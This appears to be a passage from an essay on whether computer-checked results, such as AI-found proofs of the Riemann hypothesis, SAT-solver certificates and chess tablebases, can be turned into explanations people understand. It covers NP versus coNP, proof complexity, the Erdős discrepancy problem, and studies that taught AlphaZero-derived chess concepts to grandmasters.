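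Alpöge and Claude may have tried and abandoned many ideas, but their long proof is a deduction that covers all the zeros at once, not an exhaustive search. Nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis by checking the zeros one at a time, because there are infinitely many. Davenport and colleagues mention a computation by D. Platt that confirmed it only for the zeros up to a height of 1.1 × 10^11. Nor could a single finite example establish the hypothesis. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, had argued that AI methods amount to brute-force search and can settle only logically simple statements, of the kind that such an example can establish.

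The proof therefore tests the fourth view differently from the Pythagorean triples problem, where there was perhaps nothing to understand beyond the cases. A deduction on this scale probably does contain ideas, but for now people have only the result of the check.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The certification applies four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier: the formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code must compile, the code must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid.

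The first criterion needs human judgment, because Lean can't determine what Riemann meant. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined the wording, so Alpöge couldn't have adjusted it to suit the proof. For the third criterion, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched that wording.

The fourth is the job of a *kernel*, a program that checks each step against the rules of logic. Kernels can have faults. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) mentions a bug that briefly let Coq certify false theorems in the early 2010s, and a flaw in the 1994 Pentium chip that corrupted its arithmetic. It also cites a lecture in which Ken Thompson, who built the early chess tablebase, showed that a compromised compiler can subvert a program even if its source code is correct. Yu and Jia worry that people will end up trusting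 one system they can't inspect because another such system approved it.

Their worry is fair in principle, but the checks on the Riemann proof address it about as well as anyone could want. Several groups had written checkers in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to let through the same false step as a bug in another. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules of the code passed and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out slipping in the conclusion as an extra assumption. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI tool from the same company, so they might not seem independent, but dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same file.

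Two days after the release, the German news site KIberblick wrote in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) that nobody had yet understood the proof. Alpöge, who had guided the approach, said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A version more than 200 times shorter, at 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its length alone need not keep people from understanding it. Yu and Jia put the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture at about half a million lines, for an argument that fills a few hundred printed pages. But a shorter formal proof is still written for a checker, and mathematicians would have to work out which lines contain the main ideas.

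### The medallists' declaration

Mathematicians had been arguing about this since September, when OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. According to Gamburd, about ten thousand AI agents produced it in 88 hours. It came with 616,000 lines of Lean code, and as far as was publicly known, no human had read all of the proof's 166 pages.

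Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will cut this process short. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

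Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that people learn from working on a problem even when they fail to solve it. He recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11 and discovering a useful fact about sequences instead. But he thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who value understanding because it helps them solve problems. He doesn't think the second group has the wrong temperament, and he includes himself among those the letter might seem to criticize.

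The blog Proofs and Prompts published two more replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for results. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, comes closest to the fourth view. He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury", and that nobody mourns the skill of finding longitude now that everyone has GPS.

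Nguyen is right that a mathematician can safely build on a result without understanding it. But GPS is an odd example, because engineers understand it very well. It shows that an individual user can do without an explanation, not that everyone can at once. Gamburd makes a similar distinction. A theorem that one mathematician takes on trust is like a promissory note, since anyone with the training could ask to see the demonstration. If nobody could ever follow the proof, people would have to accept the theorem as an article of faith.

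"Faith" seems too strong for the Riemann proof, though. Gamburd fears that mathematicians will have to accept such theorems on the authority of the checker and of the company that owns the AI. But anyone with a large enough computer can rerun this check, using a checker independent of Anthropic. They still wouldn't know why the hypothesis is true, but they wouldn't be taking the company's word for it.

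The best argument for wanting more than a certificate is that understanding helps people solve other problems. Avigad quotes Buzzard on the work of Peter Scholze, one of the 25 signatories, who introduced objects called perfectoid spaces. Mathematicians have since used them to prove several results whose statements don't mention perfectoid spaces, including some that had been open for decades. Knowing only that one of those results was true would not have given them a method for the others. So even on Krishnan's terms, it can be reasonable to ask why a result is true, because the answer has a use. The argument is much weaker for A's roster, since the costs may change next week and nobody expects to learn anything general from it.

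### The objective

A certificate can show that an option is best by the stated objective, but not that the objective was the right one. The Lean community could rely on a statement that experts had examined before the proof existed, whereas a roster's objective may be something that one manager typed in. The pneumonia network had the same problem. It predicted deaths accurately, but doctors needed to know which patients would be in danger without intensive care, and checking the accuracy of its predictions could not have told them that.

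Suppose A looks after a child during shift 2, and finding someone else to do so costs A the equivalent of 4 units. The program's objective includes only the employer's costs. If it also included A's, the roster the program chose would cost 19, and the cheapest roster would be the one that gives A shift 1, at 18. The certificate that 15 is the lowest total for the employer would still be correct, and so would a new certificate that 18 is the lowest total for the employer and A together, but neither would help anyone decide whether the employer ought to count A's 4 units.

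## Whether a shorter reason always exists

The manager can show that a roster costing 15 exists by producing one, but showing that no roster costs less seems to require the whole list of six totals.

The four views disagree most when a list of checked cases is the only reason anyone can give. If a shorter reason always exists, "we checked everything" is a temporary answer, and people who find it unsatisfying have reason to keep looking. If sometimes there is no shorter reason, some requests for an explanation can never be answered.

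### Proving that nothing is better

The class NP, which came up in the theory of debate, contains the yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time (a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the question's length). "Is there a roster that costs less than 19?" is in NP because any such roster serves as the certificate. The class coNP contains the questions for which every *no* has a short certificate. If the two classes are equal, then every question in NP also has short certificates for its no answers, so whenever no roster costs less than 19, there is a short proof of that.

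Most computer scientists think NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle a more famous question by showing that P, the class of questions a computer can answer quickly, is smaller than NP. If P and NP were equal, a computer could quickly answer every question in NP. The record of its work would be a short certificate for a no as well as for a yes, so NP and coNP would be equal too.

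In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a blog post of 24 November, Aaronson (2026) treats P ≠ NP as still unproved but is 96% confident that it is true. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public project in which AI agents had been working on the problem since 22 November without finding an answer. *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), a guide to unsolved problems, still listed NP versus coNP as open on 5 December.

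Researchers recently found that some searches are less necessary than they had thought. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this 1999 conjecture, the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. But according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's method beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10,000 unknowns, so it doesn't shorten any search that people could actually run.

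### Forty prices instead of a list

The accountant wanted to know why the roster can't cost less than 15. We can explain this without going through all the rosters by giving each worker and each shift a price. These prices are only numbers chosen to make the argument work, and nobody pays them.

| Worker | Shift 1 (price 0) | Shift 2 (price 2) | Shift 3 (price 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (price 4) | prices 4, cost 4 | prices 6, cost 6 | prices 5, cost 9 |
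| B (price 3) | prices 3, cost 3 | prices 5, cost 8 | prices 4, cost 9 |
| C (price 5) | prices 5, cost 5 | prices 7, cost 7 | prices 6, cost 6 |

In every cell, the worker's price plus the shift's price is at most the cost of the pairing. Every roster uses each worker once and each shift once, so its prices add up to 4 + 3 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 15. Therefore no roster can cost less than 15.

The accountant's question about every roster and A's question about one alternative can both be answered from the same six prices. Only three pairings cost more than their prices: A on shift 3 (by 4), B on shift 2 (by 3) and B on shift 3 (by 5). The total for any roster is 15 plus the excess from any of those pairings it includes. Putting A on shift 1 adds nothing itself, but it forces B onto shift 2 or shift 3, which adds at least 3, so the total is at least 18.

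With three workers, this saves little work. With 20 workers, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 assignments, but instead of going through them all, a checker can take 40 prices, make 400 comparisons and add up the prices. The Hungarian mathematician Jenő Egerváry proved in 1931 that suitable prices exist for every problem of this kind, and computers can find them quickly.

Other problems need more than prices. Suppose an employer has two teams of three people and wants to form as many pairs of teammates as possible, with nobody in two pairs. Each team can supply only one pair, so the most is two. To prove this with prices, one would give each person a price so that any two teammates' prices add up to at least 1. The number of pairs then can't exceed the total of all the prices. But the lowest possible total is 3, reached when each price is a half, so no set of prices can rule out a third pair.

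The missing idea is that when a team with an odd number of members splits into pairs, somebody is always left over. In the 1960s Jack Edmonds showed that prices and this idea together are enough to give a short proof for every problem about forming pairs. Nobody knows a set of ideas that is always enough for rosters with rest periods, qualifications and holidays. These rostering problems include some of the hardest in NP, so if such a set existed, NP would equal coNP.

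In one related case, there is now a proof that no short method exists. Multiplying the three costs in each of the six rosters and adding the products gives 1,371, the *permanent* of the cost table. Counting half of the products as negative gives the *determinant*, which a computer can work out quickly even for large tables. Aaronson reports that in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released computer-checked proofs that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As the table grows, any method that uses only additions and multiplications eventually needs more steps than any fixed power of the table's size.

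This shows that problems defined over the same list of assignments can differ greatly in how far anyone can shorten the work, so the length of the list alone doesn't indicate whether a shorter reason exists. It doesn't show that a full list is necessary. For *n* workers, the best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2^*n* steps. With 20 workers, that is about a million steps, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 products in the full list.

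### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

If 11 pigeons occupy 10 holes, at least two pigeons share a hole. Most people see this at once by counting, but it can be surprisingly hard for a computer to show without counting.

The problem can be stated without numbers, using one yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, 110 in all. One set of constraints requires every pigeon to be in some hole, and another forbids any two pigeons to share one. The task is to prove that no assignment of values to the variables satisfies all the constraints. *Resolution* is a proof system with a single rule, which derives "X or Y" from "X or p" and "Y or not p". Dean and Naibo explain that most programs of the kind that solved the Pythagorean triples problem build on this rule.

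Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle, including those nobody has thought of, must grow exponentially with the number of holes.

But Stephen Cook had already found a short proof in 1976 in a slightly stronger system, which also lets the prover introduce abbreviations. In words, it goes like this:

1. Suppose 11 pigeons sit in 10 holes and no two share.
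2. Take the last pigeon away, which leaves its hole empty.
3. If another pigeon is in the last hole, move it into the empty one.
4. Now 10 pigeons sit in 9 holes, and still no two share.
5. Repeat until two pigeons sit in one hole without sharing it, which is impossible.

The abbreviations let the proof refer to "where this pigeon is after the move". Without them, resolution has to work through the arrangements piecemeal. Someone who had only resolution proofs might wrongly conclude that the pigeonhole principle has no reason behind it. At Königsberg, Euler's distinction between odd and even numbers of bridges likewise made it unnecessary to check the routes one by one.

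So whether a short reason exists depends on which concepts a proof may use. Cook and Robert Reckhow proved that NP and coNP are equal if and only if some proof system gives a short proof of every truth of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"). Researchers have tried to prove limits like Haken's for stronger and stronger systems. According to Go Check Yourself, they have still not proved one for a system that adds a limited ability to count.

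The answer is already known for a somewhat richer language, that of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. It can express statements such as "every number is either twice some number or one more than that". A computer can in principle decide the truth of any statement in this language, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that some statements of length *n* take more than 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps to decide, where *c* is a constant. If *c* were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could need more than 10^308 steps.

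Dean and Naibo point out that this result also covers nondeterministic machines, which could guess a proof and then check it. If every true statement had a short proof in some system, such a machine would be fast, which the theorem rules out. So new concepts can't provide a short proof in every case here, even though they did for the pigeonhole principle.

A shorter reason does not always exist, but the theorem leaves open whether people ever meet cases where none exists. Rabin expected such cases to be common enough to defeat any general-purpose program for proving theorems. Dean and Naibo use his argument to conclude that finding proofs is inherently difficult for computers as well as for people. But they concede that the questions mathematicians choose to study might be easier than the worst cases, and say that nobody has a systematic account of this.

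Their forecast that AI's influence on mathematics would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" has not held up, and some recent proofs have been very short. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, called the proof surprisingly short.

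Another example is the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an OpenAI model proved in eight pages that they don't exist, after mathematicians had failed for decades. Bryce Kerr then cut the proof to six pages and Ben Green to five. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took such proofs as a strong hint that P and NP differ, because they are easy to check but were so hard to find. They are weaker evidence about NP and coNP, but they show that experts can miss a five-page reason for decades, and experts might be missing a short reason for 1.Ke6 in the same way.

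### Short descriptions of long computations

In one sense, a tablebase has a very short reason. A program containing the rules of chess, a list of six pieces and instructions for working back from checkmate will print its billions of entries. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. By this measure, the tablebase is simple, while a random string of the same length is about as complex as possible, because no program that outputs it can be much shorter than the string itself.

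But the short program is just the search, and nobody learns from it why the white king should go to e6. Dean and Naibo make a similar point about FunSearch, an AI system from Google DeepMind that found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. Its developers suggested that it succeeded because it favours short programs. Dean and Naibo reply that a program that tries every set of points is also very short, although there are more than 10^1,975 sets to try.

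In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that takes account of this. The *logical depth* of a piece of data is, roughly, the time its shortest programs need to produce it. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program just copies it out. A tablebase seems to be deep, because it has a short description but every known short program that produces it needs an enormous amount of computation.

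People who ask for an explanation of a chess move want one that is both short and quick to use. The Alignment Research Center, a group that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, discusses a relevant example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The example is AlphaZero, which learned from games against itself. A short program and a random seed are enough to reproduce AlphaZero, but only by repeating all of its training. The Center suggests that the structure of such a system might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last and faster to run.

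Some chess endings have such a series. It runs from the short program that works back from checkmate to the finished table, which is huge but gives answers instantly. For a lone pawn running to promote, players also have a rule that falls between the two. They imagine a square with one side running from the pawn to the end of the board, and the enemy king can usually catch the pawn if it can step inside. This rule is a little longer than the rules of chess alone, but a player can apply it in seconds. Nobody has found anything between the program and the table for the 262-move ending.

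### Why the limit is 1,160

A problem posed by Paul Erdős in the 1930s shows how a search and a general proof can each supply what the other lacks. In a sequence of +1s and −1s, we can choose a step, such as 3, and add up the 3rd, 6th, 9th and later terms, stopping anywhere. The sequence's *discrepancy* is the furthest any such sum gets from zero, over all steps and stopping points. Erdős conjectured that no infinite sequence of +1s and −1s has a finite discrepancy.

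If the bound is 1, the proof is short enough to give in full. After two terms, any such sum is even, so it must be 0, and the two terms must be opposite. The same goes for the third and fourth terms, and so on.

1. Counting in ones, the 5th and 6th terms are opposite, and so are the 9th and 10th.
2. Counting in fives, the 5th and 10th are opposite. So the 9th equals the 5th, which makes it opposite to the 6th.
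3. Counting in sixes, the 12th is opposite to the 6th. Counting in threes, it is opposite to the 9th.
4. So the 6th and 9th are equal, which contradicts step 2.

No 12-term sequence can stay within 1, but it is easy to find an 11-term sequence that does. Anyone who follows these four steps can see why the limit is 11.

For a bound of 2, the limit is 1,160 terms. Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, turned the problem into logical constraints and ran standard solving programs on it. One program found a sequence of 1,160 terms in about 800 seconds, which a patient person can check by hand. For 1,161 terms, there are more than 10^349 possible sequences. The program reported that none works, and a second program took about six hours to produce a certificate of around 13 gigabytes, which Konev and Lisitsa compared in size to the whole of Wikipedia.

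This is an extreme case of the asymmetry between yes and no. Konev and Lisitsa searched the certificate for a clue that might lead to a human proof. They found that the contradiction didn't need any step above 358, but didn't know whether that would help.

In 2015 Terence Tao proved Erdős's conjecture for every bound, using an ordinary mathematical argument that other mathematicians have read. His proof covers the bound of 3, for which Konev and Lisitsa had found a sequence of 13,000 terms but could get no answer at 14,000. It also removed the need for a separate search at each bound, each far longer than the one before.

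Tao's proof explains why there is a limit, but not why the limit is 1,160. If sequences of every length could stay within 2, it would be possible to piece together an infinite sequence that did too, and Tao proved that no such sequence exists. The proof would hold equally well if the limit were 2,000. A search is still the only known reason for the exact number.

Both limits arise where the requirements finally conflict, and 11 may be easier to explain than 1,160 because the conflict involves only a handful of terms for a bound of 1 and perhaps hundreds at once for a bound of 2. On Lange's view of coincidence, asking for a further reason makes sense only if something about the result is striking. Perhaps 1,160 then needs no further explanation, since it seems no more striking than 1,159. But this wouldn't distinguish it from 11, which is no more striking than 10 and which the four steps above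 seem to explain quite well.

Heule and Kullmann, who helped prove the Pythagorean triples result, conjecture that it is an "alien truth", according to Dean and Naibo. Such a truth is easy to state but has only proofs too long for anyone to survey. Someone may yet find a readable proof that a limit exists for any number of colours, but like Tao's proof, it might leave the exact limit, here 7,824, unexplained.

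### Outrageous coincidences

Tim Gowers has proposed a principle that would limit how many alien truths there can be. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Gowers's idea is that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, few mathematicians would accept that as chance. Most would expect someone to find an argument that made the extra 3s unsurprising, even if it fell short of a proof.

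A real example is that, up to most points on the number line, more primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 than leave 1. Below 100 the count is 13 to 11. Mathematicians can say roughly why: the squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, and the surplus of primes that leave 3 offsets them. But they could prove the pattern only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof of November 2026 covers only part of those assumptions.

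The Center has tried to turn Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture. It concerns *reversible circuits*, networks of simple logical operations that can also run backwards. Each circuit turns a string of 3*n* bits into another of the same length. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

Take *n* = 10, so that the strings have 30 bits. There are 2^20 inputs that end in ten zeros, or about a million. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is

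(1 − 2^−*n*)^(2^(2*n*)) ≈ e^(−2^*n*) = e^−1,024

which is about 1 in 10^445. A circuit with this property almost certainly has something about it that accounts for the property. One that flips every bit is a simple example, because it turns ten zeros at the end into ten ones.

A computer can check all million inputs for *n* = 10, but not all 2^200 for *n* = 100. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that, for every circuit with the property, accepts some short piece of advice about the circuit's structure, but rejects all advice for 99% of random circuits. The Center notes that if the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts reject. Because the checker can make mistakes on the remaining 1%, the conjecture could be true even if NP and coNP differ.

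That freedom also weakens what counts as a reason. Suppose a circuit leaves the first ten bits alone and scrambles the other twenty without any visible pattern. The same calculation now gives it about a 37% chance of having the property. Some of these circuits do have the property, and there may be nothing more to say about them, so advice that mentions only the first ten bits must be enough for the checker. The advice makes the result unsurprising but doesn't show that it is true. Harding and colleagues refused to count such a statement as an explanation when they discussed the man who takes birth control pills.

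The Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case for the principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians have long expected one to exist for every size divisible by 4. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, report that 668 was the smallest undecided size for about twenty years. In August 2026, Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle announced matrices for 668 and the eleven other undecided sizes below 2,000. Egan and colleagues checked these matrices and count 95 sizes up to 10,000 that still have no known matrix.

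A crude estimate suggests that these matrices shouldn't exist. If each pair of rows agreed in half of its places only by luck, independently of every other pair, the chance of finding even one matrix of size 668 would be less than 1 in 10^200,000. Mathematicians build the matrices with special constructions, each of which works for only some sizes, so every known matrix has its own reason for existing. But a matrix for every size divisible by 4 would look like an outrageous coincidence, and nobody has found a common reason for it. Anyone who accepts Gowers's principle has to believe that there is an undiscovered reason or that the Hadamard conjecture is false.

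The five-page proof about Landau–Siegel zeros suggests that neither belief is absurd. It is harder to say what would count as a reason, because mathematicians have an exact definition of a proof but not of the looser arguments Gowers has in mind. The Alignment Research Center admits that it has no complete list of the kinds of structure that can account for a coincidence, and that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example. Without a definition, a defender of the principle can always answer a counterexample by saying that the reason hasn't been found yet.

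The principle is also limited to mathematics, but some facts about a decision come from the world. The Center gives the example of how often people ask a chatbot for homework help and how often they ask for relationship advice. Nobody can deduce these frequencies from the chatbot's structure, so someone has to count the requests. Similarly, A's cost of 6 on shift 2 helps determine the roster but has no mathematical reason.

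A reason can exist and still be out of reach. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from the result except what it does. If a scrambled circuit had the Center's property, the original circuit and the recipe for scrambling it could serve as short advice. Someone who had only the scrambled version would have no practical way to find them. (This is one reason why the Center wants to watch neural networks while they are being trained.)

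### What would settle the matter

A proof that NP equals coNP would mean that "no roster is cheaper" always has a short certificate, whatever rules the roster must follow. A proof that they differ would mean that, for some problems, no proof system can always provide one. Either would be a major mathematical result, but it would settle less about explanation than one might hope, because "short" means something different in complexity theory than in everyday use.

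If the 262-move ending were played on a board with *n* squares along each side, its six pieces would have at most *n*^12 arrangements. That is a fixed power of *n*, so in complexity theory the whole tablebase counts as a short certificate, though no grandmaster would call it short. Even if NP equalled coNP, the certificates guaranteed by that result could be as long and unreadable as this one.

The Alignment Research Center's conjecture may never be settled. The Center suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. It says a disproof might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and turn to other research. To be convincing, a disproof would have to show that circuits can have the property without any structure that accounts for it, not just exploit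 a flaw in the conjecture's wording.

For a single result such as 1.Ke6, finding a short reason would settle the question. Players could then test whether it led them to the right moves. Proving that there is no short reason is much harder. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent system of axioms can prove only a limited amount about Kolmogorov complexity. Above a certain size, it can't prove, for any particular piece of data, that no shorter program would produce it. Formal proofs are easier to deal with, since there are only finitely many of any given length. But a page of 3,000 characters, with 100 characters to choose from, can be filled in 10^6,000 ways. The only known method that is sure to show whether any of those pages contains a valid proof that 1.Ke6 wins is to check them all.

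## Whether people can learn the reasons a search has found

A short proof that 1.Ke6 wins might not help someone play the other 261 moves. Whether a reason exists is a mathematical question, but learning it also depends on what people can remember and work out at the board. Chess players began to test their ability to do this in the 1970s, when they could play against Ken Thompson's queen-against-rook database, which never made a mistake.

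### Queen against rook

Strong players thought this ending was an easy win for the queen. In 1978 Walter Browne, the US champion, tried to win it against Belle, Thompson's chess computer, which used the database to defend. Friedel gives the starting position, one of only two in which the queen needs the full 31 moves. The fifty-move rule left Browne 19 moves to spare, but DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle* reports that he conceded a draw after 45 moves. Rubery's *MARK RUBERY CHESS* reports that he then prepared for a rematch and won the rook on move 50, the last the rule allowed.

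DavidMMIX credits the win to the last 16 moves, in which Browne repeatedly put the computer in *zugzwang*, where any move makes a player's position worse. White usually can't win Black's rook while it stays next to the black king. White therefore aims for a position where Black has no good move and the rook has to leave the king, and then looks for a check that also attacks the rook.

This reason is short, and players can use it in positions they have never seen. The French master Philidor had already described the final stage in the eighteenth century. The database showed how hard it is to reach that stage against the best defence.

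Friedel also tested the world champions Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, who failed in a hurried attempt between rounds of a tournament. Peter Leko, a 14-year-old staying at Friedel's house, failed too. The next morning he said he had worked out the strategy in bed, and he then beat the computer without a mistake. Leko had apparently seen the computer only defend, so he could hardly have copied its winning moves.

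In the 1990s the English grandmaster John Nunn wrote several books that drew advice from databases like this one. One result was the name "third-rank defence" for positions in which the rook stands on the third rank from the edge and keeps White's king away from Black's. Rubery gives an example that White can win in 19 moves, according to the tablebase. The defence therefore only delays the loss against best play, but it gives the defender something definite to aim for, and many opponents won't find the win.

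### Two bishops against a knight

People did much less well with the next ending, two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up, with the knight near a corner and its king beside it, that seemed to hold a draw. Players believed this for more than a century. In 1983 Thompson's database showed that the bishops nearly always win, in up to 66 moves, because they can eventually drive the defender out of the set-up.

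John Roycroft, a British authority on composed endgames, then spent a long time trying to master the win with the database's help, but only partly succeeded. He could look up the right answer to any position, and few people knew more about endings, so it seems unlikely that he lacked information or talent.

In a 1983 report for the European Commission, Danny Kopec and the AI researcher Donald Michie warned about machines whose knowledge fits no human concept. If such a machine helped to run a power station, its operators might be unable to tell a brilliant decision from a malfunction. Michie thought such a program could be very valuable, but he did not count it as an expert system. An expert system is meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment, and in his view it also had to give reasons in terms a specialist could relate to.

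People can learn the reasons behind some long wins. In the ending of two knights against a pawn, the longest win takes 115 moves, yet ChessBase notes that tablebases confirmed much of what Alexei Troitsky and André Chéron had worked out by hand. The central idea is simple. Two knights can't force mate against a bare king, because the king would be stalemated just before the mate. If the defender still has a pawn that can move, there is no stalemate. One knight therefore holds the pawn back until the right moment, while the other helps to trap the king.

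This plan splits a long win into stages, each with a purpose a player can check. Nobody has found such stages in the 262-move win.

### Reading concepts out of AlphaZero

A tablebase contains no concepts for people to learn, since it stores a separate result for each position. AlphaZero combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network. The network can't store every position, so it has to respond to features that many positions share, and some of these features could be reasons that people can learn.

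Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They calculated the value of many concepts, such as which side has more material, for a large set of positions. They then tested whether a simple formula could recover those values from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position. The formula worked for many concepts, although AlphaZero had trained without any human games. According to The Decoder, AlphaZero first learned the value of the pieces, then gained basic opening knowledge in a short burst, and then refined what it had learned over a long period.

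Researchers may be able to read a concept from a network even if the network doesn't use it to choose moves. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. It identified concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. Human concepts may therefore describe how such a network first processes a position better than why it picks a move.

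In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, AlphaZero's search provided a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. They defined a concept as a list of weights, most of them zero, that gives AlphaZero's activations a higher score at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the inferior lines.

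Suppose, for example, that a network had only three activations, and that they were 2, 5 and 1 after the preferred move and 2, 3 and 4 after an inferior one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would give the preferred move a score of 5 and the inferior move a score of 3. The real network has thousands of activations in the layers they used. (They also looked for concepts whose score stays lower along the preferred line, since a plan may work by avoiding something.)

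Many such lists fit a single position by accident or restate something players already know, so each candidate had to pass two tests. The first checked whether another program could learn it. Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples, and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copy trained on the concept improved much more. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

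The second test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each list of weights from patterns of activation found in human games, and then from patterns found in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both tests. A concept that passes is unusual compared with the sampled human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, but some player could still have had the idea and never written it down.

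### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

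| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score, the share of answers that matched AlphaZero's move, went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The puzzles in the last stage were new, so the grandmasters can't have been repeating moves from memory. But they may have learned only that the answers in this study tended to be strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely to affect players at this level, because such players look for unusual ideas all the time. In the 2023 version, they also mention cases in which a player considered AlphaZero's move but chose another. Such a player might improve just by trusting odd moves more.

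The human study had no control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so we can't tell how much of the rise in scores from 25% to 47% came from the concepts. In the experiment with programs, even the control copy, which studied random positions, got somewhat better at the concept puzzles. With four people and about 50 puzzles at each stage, the human study is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say.

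People can follow the reason for AlphaZero's choice in one of the puzzles. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, which provoked Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This works because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If the pawn had not moved to h6, White would be losing.

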